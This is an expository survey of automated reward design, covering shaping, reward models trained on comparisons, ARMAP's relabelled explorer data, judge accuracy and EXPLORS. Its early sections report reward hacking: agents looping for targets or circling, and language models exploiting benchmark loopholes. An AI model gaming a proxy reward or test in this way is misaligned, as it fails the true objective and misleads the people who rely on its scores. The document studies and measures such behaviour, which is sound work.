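# Automated Reward Design from Exploration Data: Methods, Failures and Transfer

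## Rewards, proxies and exploration data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In the basic setting, the function that produces the rewards is the agent's only source of information about the task. Writing this function by hand is slow, and small mistakes in it lead to odd behaviour. Automated reward design aims to have a machine write the function, or correct one that a person wrote, often using records of an agent exploring its environment.

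### A room with a key, a door and a goal

One small task can introduce most of the vocabulary. A wall with a locked door divides a room laid out on a grid of squares. The agent starts on the same side as a key and must pick it up, open the door and walk to the goal square on the other side. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses DoorKey, a standard version of this task. Its agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and has seven actions, including turning, stepping forward, and picking up or dropping an object.

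The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next action. A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of one run: the observations and actions from start to finish. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return, usually with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an agent in the room gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues use. An agent that reaches the goal on its 20th action gets a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, while one that takes 40 actions gets about 0.68. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here means the quickest route.

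A sparse reward is given only on success. It is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an agent that never reaches the goal receives only zeros. With only a sparse reward, Wang and colleagues' agent reached the goal in 99.8% of its last hundred runs in a five-by-five room, but in 2.3% in an eight-by-eight room with the same three things to do and the same budget of 3,000 training runs. A dense reward gives the agent a signal at many steps along the way, and most of the difficulty in reward design begins with deciding what that signal should be.

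### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward used in its place during training. The two nearly coincide in the grid room, but in most tasks they don't.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard illustration, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game's score comes from hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent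 higher than human players.

A specification error is a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour is best. Raising the reward for the goal square from 1 to 10 is not a specification error, because it multiplies every policy's return by ten and doesn't change their ranking. Rewarding the boat for targets instead of for finishing the race is one. The boat's behaviour is reward hacking because it raises the proxy reward while failing the true objective.

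*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts that Pan and colleagues sorted such errors into three types in 2022. Each can occur in the grid room. In a misweighting error, the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights, such as making a key worth more than the goal. In an ontological error, the reward measures the wrong quantity, such as straight-line distance to the goal when a wall stands in between. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as penalizing bumps into walls only on the near side of the door.

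*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking, under which even a slightly inaccurate proxy can be hackable. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but not hackable, since it never reverses the true ranking of two sets of clean rooms. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true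 reward does.

Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, which makes the definition a poor guide to practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy performs well. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more usable definition that starts from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that arise under the base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they usually do, but that correlation may not hold once training raises average speed by any available means.

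Reward hacking also occurs in language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool-using language models on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This compares only one pair of related models, so it suggests but doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Hacking is also harder to measure in language tasks than in a racing game, because nobody has a formula for the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works around this by scoring the same responses twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a panel of three stronger models that must all agree. Gains that appear only under the training grader suggest hacking.

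### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In the grid room, a designer might add a small bonus, say 0.2, for picking up the key, but the agent could then collect it repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again. Suppose a run ends after 100 actions and the agent can first reach the key on its fifth. Picking up and dropping the key until time runs out earns about 5.98 in total, while going straight on to the goal by action 20 earns about 1.02, so the best policy under the shaped reward never opens the door.

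This also happens outside invented examples. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then net +1, so without discounting, enough round trips earn more than any reward for reaching the goal.

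Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T actions through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

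(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each intermediate term in the sum, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

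To check this in the grid room, let the potential be 0 before the agent has the key, 0.3 with the key, 0.6 with the door open and 0 at the goal. In the run where the agent gets the key on action 5, opens the door on action 10 and reaches the goal on action 20, the first four actions earn no bonus.

| Action | Event | Bonus F | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | picks up the key | 0.297 | 0.285 |
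| 6–9 | carries it to the door | −0.003 each | −0.011 |
| 10 | opens the door | 0.294 | 0.269 |
| 11–19 | walks towards the goal | −0.006 each | −0.047 |
| 20 | reaches the goal | −0.600 | −0.496 |
| | Sum | | 0.000 |

The return is still 0.83, but the agent now gets a signal on its fifth action instead of its twentieth. It also can't gain reward by picking up the key and dropping it, because picking it up earns 0.297 and dropping it one step later costs 0.3, which is also 0.297 after discounting.

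*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in all terminal states. It must also be zero when a time limit ends a run. If the limit ends a run at action 100 with the door open and the potential still at 0.6, the agent keeps 0.22 in discounted shaping reward for a task it did not finish.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular case. In this room, a bonus for the key that the agent can collect only once would do no damage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, so the designer has to check. The theorem also doesn't cover learning speed. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, which would make learning easy, but a designer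 who knew those values would already have solved the task.

The classical guarantee carries over only partly to automated methods. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it and from relabelling the goal of a run, and points out that the guarantee covers only additions, with a potential that stays fixed during training. It therefore does not apply to a learned reward model or a generated program that replaces the original reward.

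### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A reward model is a trained network that scores trajectories or single steps, whereas reward code is a reward function written as a program. People find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to give one an absolute score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent at work, fitted a neural network to their choices, and trained the agent on the network's scores. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior with no obvious reward formula.

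The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards that the network assigns to two clips, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the judge chose. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is smallest.

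Only the difference between scores enters the formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. If all clips have the same length, adding 0.05 to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction, so comparisons can't rule out such a constant. In the grid room, an agent with this added reward would collect about 3.17 by wandering for all 100 actions without reaching the goal, but only 1.74 by reaching it on action 20. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons don't determine the zero point.

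A reward model can also be useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates n trajectories and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If a policy succeeds one time in ten, ten independent attempts include at least one success about 65% of the time, and the reward model must then score a success above the failures. A larger n also creates more chances for the reward model to overrate a bad trajectory and for the system to keep it.

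### What exploration data can supply

Both ways of using a reward model depend on which trajectories it was trained on. Exploration data are trajectories from an explorer, an agent sent into an environment to gather varied experience rather than to complete a user's task. They are easy to collect because nobody has to demonstrate anything, but their coverage can be poor. An explorer that wanders at random in the eight-by-eight room will spend nearly all its time on the near side of the door, so its trajectories provide almost no evidence about the far side for fitting a reward model. A dataset of only successful runs has the opposite gap. It contains no run that ends at the locked door without a key, so it gives no basis for training the model to score such a run low.

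A learned reward network can assign high rewards to situations it has never seen. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a grid with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner one. The agents that gathered the data mostly stayed in the inner room, so the outer room hardly appeared in the data, and the learned reward had spurious peaks there that could attract a new agent. In terms of the data, the condition of Laidlaw and colleagues means that a learned proxy tracks the true reward where the trajectories went but can be wrong elsewhere.

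There are four main routes from exploration data to a reward. The first is to relabel runs with the tasks they happened to complete and train a reward model on them. For example, a run in which the explorer happened to pick up the key can serve as an example of the task "pick up the key", and enough such examples can train a reward model for it. Another route is to rank trajectories and fit a reward to the ranking. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method that ranks an agent's own runs by the original sparse reward and infers a denser one. It struggles when successes are extremely rare, because runs that all score zero can't be ranked.

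A language model can also write reward code and revise it using the results of a training run. Wang and colleagues treat this as debugging, since first drafts fail in recurring ways. The remaining approach is to repair an existing reward. Inverse reward design, an early example, treats the designer's proxy reward as evidence about the true objective in the setting the designer had in mind, and uses it to infer what the designer probably wanted in other settings.

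### Three meanings of transfer

A reward that works for the agent it was developed with may fail for a different agent, and "transfer" can refer to any of three changes.

The mildest form of transfer is to a new learner. The room and the task stay the same, but a fresh agent with a random policy trains on the frozen reward. This relearning test shows whether the reward alone is enough to convey the task. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards fail the test has learned a policy, using the reward as a training aid, and has not learned a reward function. That seems right, though the failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants the policy.

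In transfer to a new task, the environment's rules stay the same but the aim changes. A reward model trained on fetching keys might have to score an attempt to place a ball beside a box. Researchers call the training tasks "held-in" and the tasks the model has never seen "held-out". OpenAI's post on the boat race warned about this kind of transfer. A reward inferred from many racing games in which leaving the road brings only a small penalty might apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is serious.

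The third change is to the dynamics, the rules by which an action changes the state of the environment. The floor of the grid room might become slippery, so that the agent's steps go where it intends only 80% of the time, or a robot with a different arm might take over the job. The result for potential-based shaping holds whatever the dynamics are, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, because the telescoping sum doesn't use them. A learned reward has no such guarantee. If it gives high scores to particular movements rather than to their results, it will keep rewarding those movements on a floor where they no longer lead to the goal.

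## ARMAP: a reward model trained on an explorer's trajectories

Relabelling requires less human work than most other ways of getting a reward from exploration data, because nobody has to demonstrate a task, rank trajectories or write a first reward by hand. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a reward model for language-model agents, which read text or screenshots and write out their next action. An explorer gathers trajectories, a language model describes the task each one accomplished, and a small network learns to score trajectories from these labelled examples. The agent then makes several attempts at a task, and the reward model picks among them. Because the agent itself doesn't change, the method also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

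The design assumes, as Chen and colleagues explicitly state, that judging is easier than acting in most agent tasks. Finding a particular canvas shoe on a shopping site takes a series of correct actions, while checking the purchase against the request seems to take only a comparison. If this is right, a small judge should be able to improve a much larger agent.

### From a proposed task to a training pair

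Chen and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to make the training data. Given an observation from the environment and a few example tasks, the model proposes a new task, which an agent then attempts. Since the agent often does something other than the proposed task, the model reads the finished trajectory and writes a refined task that matches it. Finally, the model changes some of the actions to produce a second trajectory that fails the refined task.

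One example pair comes from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The refined task asks for two long-lasting 4-ohm, 6-watt Bluetooth speaker units for a soundbar, for less than $50. In the successful trajectory, the agent opens a listing for a pair of 4-ohm, 6-watt speakers at $28.36 and clicks "Buy Now". In the failing one, it opens a similar listing from the same brand, where the speakers come in 10, 15 or 20 watts, writes that the product meets the 6-watt requirement, and buys a pair for $42.66. A reward model that relies on the agent's commentary will get this pair wrong, so it has to learn to use the listing itself.

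The paper shows the finished pair but not the agent's original task. Suppose that task was to buy a complete soundbar for under $50. If the agent bought loose speaker units instead, it failed, and a pipeline that kept only successes would discard the run. Relabelling keeps the run as a good example of buying speaker units.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) traces the idea to Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 technique that treats whatever goal an agent reached as if it had been the intended one. In a simple environment, this only requires replacing one set of coordinates with another. For a shopping agent, a model has to work out what the agent achieved over many steps and then write a request that the trajectory satisfies.

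Chen and colleagues made 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for the Game of 24. ScienceWorld is a text world in which agents carry out elementary science experiments, and the Game of 24 is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

### Training the scorer

The reward model starts from VILA, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. VILA normally produces text, so Chen and colleagues added a layer that converts its last internal state into a single number, the trajectory's score on the task. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry penalty that Christiano and colleagues applied to human comparisons, but here the pipeline has already labeled the better trajectory in each pair. If the reward model gives both speaker purchases the same score, the penalty is 0.69. If it scores the 6-watt purchase 3 points higher, the penalty falls to 0.05.

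The reward model worked much better when trained on comparisons than when trained to output 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Chen and colleagues used each version to pick among Llama-70B's attempts at ScienceWorld tasks. On the benchmark's unseen split, the version trained on comparisons led to a score of 57.0 and the other to 43.3. Chen and colleagues think comparison captures finer differences. Another plausible reason is that both trajectories in a pair share a task, so the model doesn't have to score easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

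### Choosing among attempts

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n selection among independent attempts. With Reflexion, an existing method for learning from trial and error, the agent makes one attempt at a time. After a poor attempt, it writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. The agent stops once the reward model's score for an attempt passes a set threshold, and that attempt becomes the answer.

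Monte Carlo tree search works inside an attempt as well. It builds a tree in which each node is a state, such as a page of search results, and each branch is an action. It extends branches that have led to high predicted rewards and those it has rarely visited. In one WebShop example, the first product search returns nothing suitable, so the tree search goes back and searches again, while the ordinary agents continue with the poor results. Going back is easy in a simulated shop, but a purchase on a real site is harder to undo.

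Each method could explore at most 10 trajectories per task on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and 100 in the Game of 24.

### How much the scores improved

The table gives average scores for four agents. "Greedy" means the agent makes one attempt without a reward model, always choosing its most probable output.

| Agent | Greedy | Reflexion | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 37.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
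| Llama-8B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi-3.8B | 17.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

Every agent improved with every method, but the guided agents could use ten or a hundred times as many attempts as the greedy one.

The averages also give equal weight to three environments with very different results. With tree search, Llama-70B rose from 50.4 to 66.8 on WebShop and from 6.0 to 24.0 in the Game of 24. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, Llama-70B started at 55.1 and reached only 55.9 with tree search, 56.7 with Reflexion and 57.0 with best-of-n. Phi-3.8B, a much weaker agent, rose from 6.5 to 24.3 on the same tasks with tree search.

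Chen and colleagues suggest that weak agents gain more because they produce more bad trajectories for the reward model to reject. The results table suggests that randomness in the agent's choices also matters. The agent has to choose its actions partly at random to produce ten different attempts, and a single randomised attempt by Llama-70B scores 50.6 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, 4.5 points below greedy. Best-of-n scores 6.4 points higher than a single randomised attempt, but about two-thirds of that gain only makes up for the randomness.

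A poor reward model can be worse than none. When Chen and colleagues replaced VILA with LLaVA-13B, an older and larger vision-language model, best-of-n took Llama-70B to 44.3 on the seen split of ScienceWorld. A single randomised attempt scores 53.9 there, so picking an attempt at random would have worked better than using this reward model. Training VILA on a twenty-fifth of the data, about 160 pairs, gave 50.6. Chen and colleagues write that performance "does not dramatically decrease" with so little data, and for Phi-3.8B the small dataset still beat greedy decoding, but Llama-70B would have done better without a reward model. A 13-billion-parameter VILA raised Llama-70B to 61.2 on seen tasks and 60.7 on unseen ones, so the small gain in the main table partly reflects the size of the reward model.

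All four agents are 2024 models, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how agents perform in late 2026. A comparison with a stronger agent from the same year is more informative. Chen and colleagues had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o make five attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Choosing among the attempts by reward raised its success rate from 90% to 95% on one set of tasks and from 82% to 84% on another. Selection has little room to improve results when an agent already succeeds 90% of the time.

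### Adding a price penalty

The reward is used only when the agent runs, so a user can change the objective without retraining anything. Chen and colleagues tried this on WebShop by subtracting the product's price from the reward. With tree search, the average price fell from $97.90 to $69.00 and the task score fell from 66.8 to 62.4. With best-of-n, the price fell from $102.20 to $65.50 and the score from 62.0 to 57.5. Penalising the number of actions reduced tree search's actions from 4.5 to 4.0 and its score by only 1.3 points.

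Some loss is to be expected, since the cheapest product often doesn't fit the request best. But someone still has to decide how many points of task score a dollar is worth. The comparisons used in training contain no information about that, and a bad choice would be an ordinary misweighting error.

### Is judging really easier than acting?

To test their premise, Chen and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter VILA model to act by imitating the successful trajectories in the reward model's training data. It scored 18.6 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, while Phi-3.8B, guided by the learned reward through tree search, scored 28.3. The researchers conclude that learning a policy is harder than learning a reward model.

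The experiment doesn't isolate that difference, because the guided agent starts from a different base model and also uses search. The guided agent scores 20.0 with best-of-n instead of tree search, only 1.4 points above the imitator. Most of the gap seems to come from tree search, and the experiment only modestly supports the premise.

A second comparison is stronger evidence for training a specialised judge. When Chen and colleagues prompted Llama-70B to score the trajectories, with no reward training, Phi-3.8B reached 26.5 with tree search and 16.0 with best-of-n. With the learned reward model, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-70B, it reached 28.3 and 20.0.

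Whether judging a solution is easier than finding one probably depends on the task. Anyone can check a Game of 24 solution by confirming that it uses each number once and comes to 24, while finding one takes trial and error. In one task from the appendix on failure cases, an agent had to point out the animals with the longest and shortest life spans. Judging the answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, and the reward model couldn't assess how long dragonflies and chipmunks live. In another case, a shopper wanted a blackout shade in a given size and colour, and the reward model gave colour more weight than size, although a shade of the wrong size is useless.

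Larger tests of judges also count against treating the premise as a general rule. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 trajectories from web agents and compared 12 language-model judges with the labels. The best judge had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the trajectories it accepted were failures. Hand-written rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but missed 44% of the successes.

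Newer judges are better but still make many mistakes. On 292 of the same trajectories, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a small specialised judge had 77.4% precision and found 70.7% of the successes. This judge ranked trajectories about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. All the judges had trouble spotting unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the basket. On long computer tasks, *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports that the best judge, GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, reached 80.9% accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. The same model reached 68.6% with a direct prompt.

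That difference suggests that good judging takes engineering. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes a list of criteria from the task alone, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and checks separately for side effects. An expert built it over three weeks and 32 experiments, ending with about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. On 140 labelled trajectories, it accepted 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. An older judge accepted 45% of failures and rejected 24% of successes. Giving the older judge a newer language model reduced the failures it accepted to 10%, but raised the successes it rejected to 44%. On a second set of trajectories, the new judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, so part of the remaining disagreement is over what counts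 as success.

Errors of this size matter more when an agent trains on the judgements, which ARMAP's agents don't do. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes four training runs on phone tasks that differed only in the source of the reward. A rule-based checker with 94.6% accuracy produced an agent that succeeded on 54.6% of the easy tasks. Two judges with 88.8% accuracy produced agents that succeeded on 42.6% and 39.9%. A drop of about six points in accuracy therefore came with a loss of at least twelve points in success, though four runs are too few to establish an exact relationship.

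### Where errors enter the training pairs

The quality of ARMAP's training pairs limits its reward model, and nobody checks the pairs by hand. If the language model misdescribes what a trajectory achieved, the pair contains a failure labeled as a success. The edited trajectory also fails, so the reward model is trained to prefer one failure to another.

The speaker pair may contain a mild case. The task requires long-lasting units, but in the steps printed in the paper, the agent goes from the listing to the purchase without opening the description or the list of features, and the product's title doesn't mention durability. Training still treats the purchase as meeting the whole request. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to ignore conditions that only a product's description can confirm.

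That is an inference, but it fits what Chen and colleagues call the most common failure, in which the reward model doesn't account for one of several conditions. In their example, it accounts for price and size but not for a requirement about fluoride, a detail found in the product description. They propose adding training tasks with more complex conditions and having a prompted language model correct the scores with outside knowledge.

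Chen and colleagues report no error rate for their relabels, but Ding measured one in a similar pipeline. Ding relabelled failed web-agent trajectories to train the agents on them, and human annotators checked samples of the new task descriptions. With no filter on the relabelling model's confidence, 15.0% were invalid. A filter with one model as judge reduced this to 5.9%, and requiring two models from different developers to agree reduced it to 2.9%. Without the filter, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent fell from 26.5% to 22.3%.

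The ARMAP pipeline has no comparable filter. If its relabels were wrong as often as Ding's unfiltered ones, about 365 of the 2,436 WebShop pairs would contain a false success. The true number could be quite different because the models and tasks differ. Filters also miss some errors. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for agents on graphical interfaces, checks its trajectories against summarised task descriptions, and human reviewers agreed with the automatic check on 87 of 100.

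Another weakness is that some of the failing trajectories are too easy to spot. The 20-watt speakers make a good failing example because everything except the power looks right. In a ScienceWorld pair, by contrast, the task is to move a jug from the greenhouse to a green box in the kitchen. The failing agent tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and then itself to a bathtub, which the environment rejects as an unknown action. A reward model could learn to give low scores to such nonsensical actions without checking where the jug is.

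Real failures are often more convincing. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalyses the AgentRewardBench labels and finds that judges tend to accept more failed trajectories from stronger agents. The correlation between an agent's success rate and false acceptances was positive for all 15 judges, averaging 0.80, although the data cover only four agents. This doesn't test ARMAP directly, but it suggests that a reward model trained on clumsy failures will face failures that are harder to detect as agents improve.

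In one Game of 24 example, an agent used the number 8 twice and claimed to have reached 24, and the reward model preferred a correct solution. This suggests that the reward model doesn't just look for 24 at the end, which it could have learned to do because the failing solution printed from the training data visibly ends at 4. Chen and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the method, so it shows that the reward model can catch such an error but not how often it does. They judge the reward model by the scores of the agents it guides, and don't report its accuracy on a labelled set of real failures.

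### Explorers that cover too little

Even perfect labels give the reward model no information about places the explorer never visited. If the explorer seldom opens product descriptions, the training data will contain few cases in which a description decides the outcome. The model's scores for such cases are extrapolations, like the false peaks that McKinney and colleagues found in a room their data barely covered.

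Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much of an environment agents cover when they have no task. They took a list of checkpoints from each simulator's internal state, including places, objects and possible actions such as opening a drawer. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that an agent reaches:

coverage = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints

Each agent had up to 100 steps to explore household, science and crafting environments, all presented as text. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, covered 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. The same training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coverage from 22.2% to 12.6%. In one bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks looked around once and reported that it was done, while an agent also trained on exploration took 49 steps and covered 87%.

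An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks gets no reward for opening a drawer it doesn't need. Ye and colleagues therefore added one exploration run for every five task runs and rewarded the exploration runs for coverage. For Qwen3-4B, average task success rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, or to 79.5% when the agent could explore before starting its task.

How far these figures apply to ARMAP is uncertain. Its explorer pursued proposed tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not train it with task rewards. Its coverage may also have been low, since Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same family as the explorer, covered 33.7% of ScienceWorld in the test by Ye and colleagues. Newer models cover far more. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, covered 89.3% without special training. A stronger explorer is therefore an easy upgrade for the pipeline, though Ye and colleagues measured its effect on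 task success, not on a reward model.

*AutoPlay*, a system from Apple, separates exploration from task writing. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) gave an explorer the sole goal of finding new screens and functions in phone and desktop apps. It used summaries of its earlier runs to keep track of where it had already been. A second model then read each trajectory, along with guidelines on what makes a good task, and proposed several tasks the app could support. GPT-4o attempted the tasks and also judged the attempts. About 8,000 of the roughly 20,000 phone tasks yielded trajectories that passed, and these became training data for new agents.

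Ramrakhya and colleagues compared AutoPlay with a relabelling method much closer to ARMAP's, in which a model proposes a series of short subgoals, an agent carries them out, and a summary of the whole run becomes the task. Each method generated 5,000 phone tasks. GPT-4o completed 56.4% of the relabelled tasks and 46.0% of AutoPlay's. But on a standard set of phone tasks, agents trained on the relabelled tasks succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 38.2% for agents trained on AutoPlay's tasks and 28.8% for agents trained on tasks written without any exploration.

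Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute the poor result to the tasks being easier and less varied. Relabelling can only produce tasks that an agent has already done, so it favours tasks within that agent's abilities. The same bias could affect a reward model trained on relabelled trajectories, although this experiment trained policies. AgentRM, another reward model for language-model agents, is more directly relevant to how reward models score unfamiliar tasks.

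Further training with reinforcement learning on AutoPlay's tasks raised a 3-billion-parameter agent from 34.2% to 39.9% on the same phone tasks. A prompted vision-language model judged each attempt as a success or a failure. Exploration alone was not enough to make the tasks useful, since the 7-billion-parameter agent in the comparison scored 26.7% without the written guidelines, rather than 38.2%. On desktop computers, AutoPlay produced too few tasks that involved several apps, command-line scripts or web searches, which Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute to guidelines that were not varied enough.

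## EXPLORS: an agent that builds its own intermediate rewards

ARMAP starts with no reward. Many other tasks have a correct reward, but agents receive it too rarely to learn much from it, as with the goal square in the eight-by-eight room. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022) proposed EXPLORS for such tasks in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, and Devidze's thesis also has a chapter on it. EXPLORS supplements the sparse reward with a bonus for reaching rarely visited states and a learned reward that changes according to what helps the agent obtain the sparse one.

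### Paying for new places

An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If an environment has few enough states to list, a program can count the visits to each one and add a bonus that shrinks as the count n grows. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives 1/n and 1/√n as common choices. Counting is little use in large environments, where an agent sees most states at most once, so nearly every state looks new. *#Exploration* (2016) instead groups similar states with a hash function and counts visits to each group. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a bonus of this kind to language models.

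With the settings that Devidze and colleagues used, the EXPLORS bonus for a state with n earlier visits is

B = 1 / √(1 + n)

A new state pays 1, a state with three earlier visits pays 0.5, and one with 99 pays 0.1.

A bonus alone rewards novelty whether or not it is useful, so an agent that has already found the goal is still rewarded for looking elsewhere. In the extreme case, known as the noisy TV problem, an agent can keep watching a screen of random static forever because it always looks new.

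### Learning a reward from its effect on the policy

The full EXPLORS reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

R̂ = R(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s′)

Here R is the original sparse reward and R_φ is the learned part, which depends on adjustable numbers φ. In a small environment, φ can be a table with one entry for each state and action.

A good R_φ is one that makes the agent better at earning R. Devidze and colleagues express this as a problem with two levels, where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the size of a training step, and J(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under reward R:

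choose φ to maximise J(π_θ(φ), R)

where θ(φ) = θ + α ∇_θ J(π_θ, R̂)

In the lower line, an agent takes one training step on the full reward R̂. The upper line scores the resulting policy on the sparse reward alone, so the learned reward matters only through the change it produces in the policy.

Solving this exactly would mean tracing how each entry of φ alters the policy. The researchers simplify by assuming a learner that looks only one step ahead, which forces the learned reward to make good actions pay immediately. After each batch of runs, the update is

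φ ← φ + η Σ π(a|s) · (G − V(s)) · ∇_φ [R_φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) R_φ(s, b)]

The outer sum runs over the steps in recent trajectories. G is the sparse return that followed the step, V(s) is a running estimate of the agent's usual return from that state, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action, and η is a learning rate. The square bracket compares the learned reward for the chosen action with the average over all actions available in that state.

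The update raises an action's learned reward relative to the alternatives when the action led to more of the sparse reward than usual, and lowers it when the action led to less. The update needs only recorded runs and action probabilities, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. LIRPG, an earlier method with the same two-level objective, works only with agents whose policy can be differentiated.

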